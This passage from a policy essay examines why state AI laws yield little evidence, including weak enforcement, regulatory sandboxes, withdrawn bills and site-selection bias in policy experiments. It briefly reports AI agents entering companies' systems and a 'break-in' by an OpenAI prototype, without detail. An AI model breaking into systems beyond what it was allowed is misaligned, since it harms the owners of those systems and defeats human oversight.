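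The 18 audits are also poor evidence about hiring software in general, because an employer whose tool performed badly had a strong incentive to decide that the law didn't apply. City rules let some employers rely on data pooled from other users of the same tool, so readers may learn little from a published ratio about the employer that posted it.

A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller's office found that New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had relied mostly on complaints to enforce the law and had received only two in about two years. When auditors called the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, operators misdirected three-quarters of the calls. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

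Some of those 17 may be lawful, because the auditors faced the same uncertainty about which tools count. But the comparison shows that the shortage of evidence came partly from weak enforcement. SB 53 has a similar weakness, since a developer is the first to decide whether an event is reportable. The people affected may also not know enough to complain, because a job applicant can't see the software that rejected them, and a company whose systems an AI agent has entered may not know whose agent it was.

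### Supervised trials in Utah and Texas

Utah and Texas have tried to learn about AI through regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a product under state supervision while the state suspends certain rules or reduces the penalties for breaking them.

Utah's 2024 AI law created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, with a "learning laboratory" that signs such agreements. The laboratory started with mental health. In 2025 the office published advice for therapists who use AI, and the legislature drew on the laboratory's work in passing a law on mental health chatbots. Other states can easily borrow both, but neither measures how well the products worked.

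A newer Utah trial could produce better data. In January 2026 the state let Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for some chronic conditions without a doctor approving each one. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. If Utah publishes the share of renewals those doctors would have refused, legislatures elsewhere could use it to decide whether to allow or ban the practice.

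Texas created its sandbox in the same 2025 act that restricted a few uses of AI. The program opened in January 2026, and a trial can last up to 36 months. Participants report every three months to the state's Department of Information Resources on how their systems perform, how they reduce risks and what users think. The department reports to the legislature once a year. The sandbox's reporting schedule is more demanding than SB 53's incident rule because companies must report even when nothing has gone wrong. But the program is so new that it is unlikely to produce much evidence before 2027.

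Companies volunteer for regulatory sandboxes, so the trials mostly involve firms confident enough to let a regulator watch. Careless landlords and insurers will not apply, though their mistakes are the ones a state most needs to know about.

### Evidence that nobody collected

When legislators withdraw or rewrite a law before it takes effect, the state loses the evidence the law would have produced, along with its protections. Colorado's original AI act would have required employers, lenders, landlords and others to assess their high-risk systems regularly and to notify the attorney general if they discovered discrimination. The replacement instead requires notices to individual applicants. An applicant who is denied a loan may learn why, but state officials will not have assessments showing whether lending software treats groups differently.

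Louisiana legislators shelved a bill that would have required employers to disclose their use of AI in employment decisions. Without such disclosure, researchers can't even count how many workers the software affects.

The frontier laws also produce less evidence than they could have, mostly because of amendments. OpenAI's break-in involved a prototype that only its staff could use, and it injured nobody. The version of SB 53 before the September 2025 amendments might therefore have given the public some warning about the danger and the state a report afterwards.

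Utah's HB 286, which didn't require an injury either, might have made a similar break-in reportable. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the OpenAI incident. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the bill would also have required yearly outside audits, and the state would have at least some of them by now.

Withdrawn laws also leave the costs of regulation unmeasured. Colorado's leaders delayed and then replaced their act partly because they feared it would drive businesses out of the state. The original never took effect, so nobody will find out whether businesses would have left.

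## Whether lessons from self-selected states hold elsewhere

If a few states pass AI rules despite the federal penalty, legislators elsewhere can watch what happens and copy whatever works. Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis gave this idea its best-known form in a 1932 dissent, in a case about whether Oklahoma could require companies to get a license to sell ice. He wrote that "a single courageous state may, if its citizens choose, serve as a laboratory" for new policies without risk to the rest of the country.

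A new state law is less informative than a laboratory experiment because states choose whether to pass it. In a medical trial, researchers assign patients at random to a drug or a placebo, so apart from the drug the two groups differ only by chance. A state is more likely to pass a law if its voters want it and its officials can enforce it, and both of those also affect how well the law works. Researchers can partly make up for the missing placebo group by comparing the state with similar states that have no such law. That may give them a fair estimate of the law's effect in states that chose to pass it, but they would still learn little about its effect in other states.

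### How the error arises

Site-selection bias is the average effect of a law in the states that adopted it minus the average effect it would have across all states:

$$\text{bias} = \bar\tau_{\text{adopters}} - \bar\tau_{\text{all}}$$

Here $\tau$ is the law's effect in a state, and the bar means an average. In an invented example, a rule on how hospitals use AI would cut a certain kind of medical error by 30 percent in three states with well-staffed regulators, and by 5 percent in seven others. The average across all ten is

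$$\frac{3 \times 30 + 7 \times 5}{10} = 12.5$$

If only the three well-staffed states adopt the rule, every study will find a 30 percent cut, which is 17.5 points more than the average effect across all ten states. That estimate is correct for the three states, but a legislator in one of the other seven who copies the rule expecting the same result will get a 5 percent cut.

The same bias equals the share of states that did not adopt the rule (0.7) times the gap between the rule's effects in adopting and non-adopting states (25 points). So it is zero if the rule works equally well everywhere, and for a given gap it shrinks as more states adopt.

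Self-selection can also make a law look less effective than it would be elsewhere. A state that is quick to regulate may already have other good laws on the subject, which leaves less for a new one to fix. A rule against biased hiring software might do less in a state with a strong civil rights agency than in a state with none.

### Energy reports and Chinese policy trials

Measuring the bias requires many evaluations of the same program in different places, which are rare. The company Opower happened to produce them by mailing households reports that compare their electricity use with their neighbors' and suggest ways to save. It usually withholds the reports from a random group so that utilities can measure the effect. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, collected 111 of these randomized trials, covering 8.6 million households at 58 utilities.

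Allcott used detailed data on the 508,000 households in the first ten trials to predict the savings in the next 101. Those later trials cut electricity use by an average of 1.26 percent. Although two standard forecasting methods adjusted for differences between households, such as electric heating, they overestimated the savings by 0.41 and 0.66 percentage points, or roughly one-third and one-half too high. In a nationwide program, errors of this size would amount to $560 million to $920 million of electricity in the first year. One of the forecasts was less accurate than the plain average of the first ten trials, which was 1.7 percent.

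The early trials were unrepresentative, though nobody had rigged them. Utilities sensibly started with the customers who used the most electricity and so had the most to cut. Utilities in richer and more environmentally minded areas were more eager to join, and their customers responded more. Many investor-owned utilities waited until others had shown that the program worked, and then saved less. A similar mix of eager officials and receptive residents probably helps explain which states regulate AI. Legislators will also have much weaker evidence about AI laws than ten randomized trials would provide.

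Hospitals give an example closer to AI. Of 4,653 American hospitals, 1,722 have hosted a drug trial. Allcott found that these hospitals are larger, more urban and better equipped than the rest. In the 1990s, two large trials found that an operation to clear the carotid artery in the neck was fairly effective, and its use nearly doubled. But the trials admitted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. A broader study later found that significantly more patients died at hospitals outside the trials, and some of those patients might have done better on drugs than with surgery.

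China provides the largest collection of government policy trials. The central government often tests a policy in a few places before deciding whether to apply it nationally. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) used 19,812 government documents to identify 633 such trials between 1980 and 2020. In 80.7 percent of them, the test sites were richer on average than the places left out. If officials had chosen sites at random, the figure would have been around 50 percent.

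Politics explained nearly half of this tilt. Local leaders who took part in a successful trial were 22 percent more likely to be promoted, so ambitious ones had a reason to join. Ministers also favored provinces where they used to work. The sites were less representative when localities could volunteer than when the central government chose the sites.

Local officials also tried unusually hard to make the trials succeed, spending about 5 percent more on the policy area while a trial was running. Other localities did not raise their spending when the policy went national. Wang and Yang found that the central government did not fully account for any of this. It was more likely to adopt a policy nationally if the test sites happened to get a windfall from land sales during the trial, although the windfall had nothing to do with the policy's merits. Places that resembled the test sites gained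 the most from the national version.

Every American state that regulates AI chose to do so, which would suggest a larger bias in the United States than in China. However, Wang and Yang point out that DellaVigna and Kim found little tilt toward richer states among those that lead on new policies. The Chinese figures therefore show what can happen when volunteers run policy trials, but they probably overstate the bias for ordinary state laws. Frontier AI laws may be an exception, since all three states that have them are rich.

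### Why states wait for one another

Site-selection bias would matter less if many states tried many different rules, but several models of federalism predict that too few states will experiment, even when Washington doesn't punish them for it.

The reason is free-riding. A politician who tries a new policy takes the blame if it fails, while politicians elsewhere can copy it if it succeeds. Rose-Ackerman (1980), in *Risk Taking and Reelection*, first worked out how this weakens the incentive to experiment for politicians who want reelection. Callander and Harstad (2013), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, use a simple model of the problem. Suppose an experiment costs a state 0.3, has a 50 percent chance of success, and is worth 1 if it succeeds.

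- A state on its own will experiment, because its expected gain of 0.5 exceeds the cost.
- If a similar neighbor is experimenting too, the state's own experiment helps it only when it succeeds and the neighbor's fails. The chance of that is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is less than the cost, so the state waits.
- The neighbor would also gain from copying the state's success. Counting both states, the second experiment is worth 0.5, so they would be better off if it went ahead.

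With three other states already experimenting, the expected gain to a fourth falls to 0.5 × 0.5³, or about 0.06.

The states in this model also choose which policy to test. Ideally, each would test something close enough to its neighbor's preferences for the neighbor to use the result. Left to themselves, states may instead test policies their neighbors would dislike, which discourages free-riding because the neighbors then have to run their own experiments. Callander and Harstad show that states may even move away from their own preferred policies to do this. They observe that Brandeis was perhaps right that one state's experiment brings no risk to the others, but that it may bring them no benefit either.

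New York and Illinois borrowed much of California's wording for their frontier AI laws. This resembles a problem that *Political decentralization and policy experimentation* (Cai and Treisman 2007) describes, in which governments that act without coordinating may all pick the same most promising experiment and learn less than if they had tried several. The three states require nearly the same safety plans, with Illinois's audits the main exception, so their laws will reveal little about whether licensing or mandatory testing would work better.

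Congress can improve states' incentives by waiting to set a national policy. In Callander and Harstad's model, states experiment first, and the central government later imposes one of the tested policies on all of them. Each state hopes its own policy will be chosen, so it has a reason to try a good one that the others could accept. For states with similar preferences, this arrangement raises the incentive to experiment mainly when experiments are more likely to fail than to succeed. Callander told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015) that such federal guidance was "exactly what's needed to unleash the full power of laboratory innovation."

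The FRONTIER Act partly fits this pattern because it would replace the three state frontier laws with national rules that resemble them. The 2025 moratorium and the December executive order do not fit it, because they discourage state laws before anyone has seen the results. Even the FRONTIER Act would have set national rules in 2026 based on very little evidence.

*Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking* (Melnick 2025), however, finds that countries tend to strengthen their climate policies together, even though each could free-ride on the others. Melnick's explanation is that one country's policy signals to others that going green is practical and economically worthwhile. California's law may likewise have encouraged New York and Illinois to act instead of waiting.

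### When adoption says nothing about success

States may also pass the same law without learning from one another. *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* (Volden, Ting and Carpenter, 2008) compares two versions of a model in which everyone knows whether a policy is liberal or conservative, but nobody knows how well it works until someone tries it. States learn only from their own experience in one version, and from one another in the other. Much of the accepted evidence that laws spread by learning fits the version in which states learn only from their own experience.

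As Wikisum's *Volden, Ting, and Carpenter* describes the process, a very liberal state adopts the liberal policy whatever results it expects, and a very conservative state rejects it. Only moderate states weigh how well the policy works against how much they like it. They may try it, and they return to the old policy if it disappoints. When states can watch each other, some moderates wait, so fewer of them experiment.

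If this is right, a law's survival in a strongly committed state is poor evidence that it works. California would probably keep SB 53 even if it did little for safety. If a moderate state passed a frontier law and kept it for five years, that would be much better evidence for other legislators, but the model suggests moderate states are the ones tempted to wait.

Volden, Ting and Carpenter wrote that systematic evidence of governments learning from each other "has been limited." Gilardi (2010) thought that was perhaps too pessimistic but agreed that researchers had found learning especially hard to identify. *How Do Public Officials Learn About Policy?* explains that it is even harder to identify among governments run by the same party, because they may arrive at the same policy independently.

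### Learning from the other party

Researchers can test experimentally whether a party label itself matters by describing the same policy differently to different officials. In *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion*, Butler, Volden and colleagues (2015) ran such experiments in surveys of local policymakers across the country. They described policies on commercial zoning and home foreclosures that other communities had tried, and asked officials whether they wanted to learn more. Both policies involved more government intervention, and liberal officials were more interested than conservative ones.

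The researchers then varied whether the description called the policy a success or a failure, and whether it said Republicans or Democrats had adopted it. Conservatives who read either that the policy had succeeded or that Republicans had adopted it were as interested as liberals had been without this information. About two-thirds of these conservatives wanted to know more.

Butler and Pereira's *How Does Partisanship Influence Policy Diffusion?* gives two possible reasons why a party label might have this effect. Officials may treat the label as a clue about whether the policy would suit them, or they may imitate their own side. If they are only imitating, learning more about the policy's strengths and weaknesses should not change their minds.

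Asking to learn more is a very small commitment, and no president had attacked the zoning policies. A Republican speaker who hears that California's frontier law is a success also has to consider how the White House would react. Still, the result suggests that Republican states that regulate AI would be especially useful examples. If Utah had passed HB 286, legislators in Idaho or Tennessee could have asked Republican colleagues there how it was working, but the memo helped kill the bill.

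A clearly documented success might be equally useful to other states no matter which state achieved it. But frontier AI laws mostly aim to prevent rare disasters, so a year without one is hard to present as a success.

### Are the states really the laboratories?

Legal scholars have drawn on this research to dispute how far courts and Congress should rely on Brandeis's image of states as laboratories. Brian Galle and Joseph Leahy, in *Laboratories of Democracy?* (2009), took free-riding seriously and asked when a state would still gain enough to innovate. If the only problem is that states experiment too little, federal funding for experiments could fix it.

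Michael Livermore's *The Perils of Experimentation* (2017) argues that state experiments reveal which campaign tactics work and how to win political advantage, as well as which policies help the public. People can use the political knowledge for selfish ends, and more experiments would make this problem worse. The AI companies' experience fits this well. In 2024 they saw which parts of SB 1047 drew the most effective opposition, and by 2025 legislators had dropped most of those parts from SB 53. A company that fights a bill in one state also learns something about fighting bills in other states.

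Charles Tyler and Heather Gerken, in *The Myth of the Laboratories of Democracy* (2022), doubt that states do most of the experimenting. They argue that networks of interest groups, activists and funders do much of the work of developing new policies, then persuade state politicians to adopt them. Wyoming, for example, copied the text of its school guidance on AI from the TeachAI template. On this view, a state's wealth may matter less than whether a network has chosen to work there. That makes site-selection bias harder to correct, because researchers can look up a state's income but can't easily measure how much help its legislators got.

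Tyler and Gerken would have courts set fair rules for competition between political networks rather than try to protect states' independence. Livermore would weigh the useful information that decentralization produces against the harmful kind. In AI, these political networks already include developers, trade groups, safety organizations and the White House, all of which work in several states at once.

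### Facts about models and facts about places

How much the bias matters for AI depends on what legislators want to learn. If a test shows that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the result is as true in Mississippi as in California, because the developer sells the same model in both. So it doesn't matter that the states collecting such evidence are rich and Democratic, as long as they publish or share it. SB 53 has produced little new evidence of this kind so far, but that is because of its reporting rules, not because of which states choose to regulate.

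Frontier developers sell nationwide, so any benefit of SB 53 reaches Texans too, and researchers can't measure the law's effect by comparing Texas with California. They would have to compare companies instead, such as those just above and just below the $500 million revenue line. That comparison would be very weak because there are so few frontier developers.

Researchers can compare states with and without rules on hospitals, employers and landlords, but the findings may not apply elsewhere.

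A law that works in a state with plenty of lawyers and investigators may do little in a state that copies the text without hiring any. Officials in the first states to pass a law may also try harder than those who copy it, as Chinese officials did, since a governor who has called a law a blueprint for other states does not want it to fail. Even a large, rich government may enforce a law weakly, as New York City did with its law on hiring software. A legislator elsewhere who reads that the city's law achieved little can't tell whether the rule or its enforcement was at fault.

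The same model can be safe in one place and risky in another, depending on who checks its work. If Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals goes well, part of the reason may be that doctors checked the early renewals. A rural clinic with one overworked doctor might catch fewer mistakes. Allcott's figures on trial hospitals suggest that tests of medical AI will also tend to happen in large, better-equipped urban hospitals.

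Self-selection bias probably makes regulation look cheaper than it would be in other states. A regulator's fixed costs weigh more on a small state, and large companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones. A state whose economy depends on small employers can't assume that a rule on hiring software will cost them what it cost employers in New York.

### What the federal threat takes out of the sample

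The threat to withhold broadband money makes the second kind of evidence worse, if it works as intended. Return to the ten states, and suppose that without any threat two of the seven less well-staffed states would also adopt the hospital rule. The average effect among the five adopters would be

$$\frac{3 \times 30 + 2 \times 5}{5} = 20$$

The bias is now 7.5 points instead of 17.5 and, more importantly, researchers could correct it. They would see that the rule cuts errors by 30 percent in one kind of state and by 5 percent in the other. Weighting each figure by the number of states of that kind gives the true average, 12.5 percent. If the threat leads those two states to drop the rule, researchers will see only the 30 percent figure.

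The evidence lacks what Allcott calls "external overlap", meaning every kind of place that might use the results has some chance of being in the study. Without it, statistical adjustment can't help, because the study has no data on the kinds of places left out. Researchers would learn more from even one poor state with the rule than from a fourth rich one.

Under the opt-out rule, a stronger threat first removes the states that depend most on federal money and care least about AI. The two states in the example are the most likely to drop out. They might not have been typical of the seven, since a poor state that regulates AI without being pushed is probably unusually keen to do so. But they would have been a better guide to the others than California.

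Louisiana comes closest to a real case. Its legislators withdrew several AI bills, citing broadband money. If the state's bill on AI in medical treatment had passed, officials in Mississippi and Alabama could have learned what it cost and how companies responded in a state much like their own.

Self-selection limits the lessons much more on some subjects than on others. Democratic-run and Republican-run states have both passed laws on chatbots and on health insurers' use of AI, so researchers can compare them. The few rules on hiring software are all in places run by Democrats. Even if those rules succeed, there will be no evidence on whether they would work in Republican-run states.

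Washington could use grants to widen the sample of states instead of narrowing it. Cai and Treisman describe how the British government ran well over 100 pilot schemes in five years, choosing sites to provide proper comparisons or to see how local conditions changed the results. A federal grant could likewise pay several poor states and several rich ones to test the same rule on hiring or medical AI. This would avoid relying on volunteers only if enough of the invited states agreed. In the 1980s, the federal government hoped to evaluate job training at randomly chosen sites, but only 16 of the 200 it approached took part.

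National politicians also have biases about where to test policies. In Cai and Treisman's model, candidates for national office who need only some districts to win put the riskiest experiments in the others. A president who chose the test sites for AI rules might likewise put the riskiest experiments in states that had voted for the other party.
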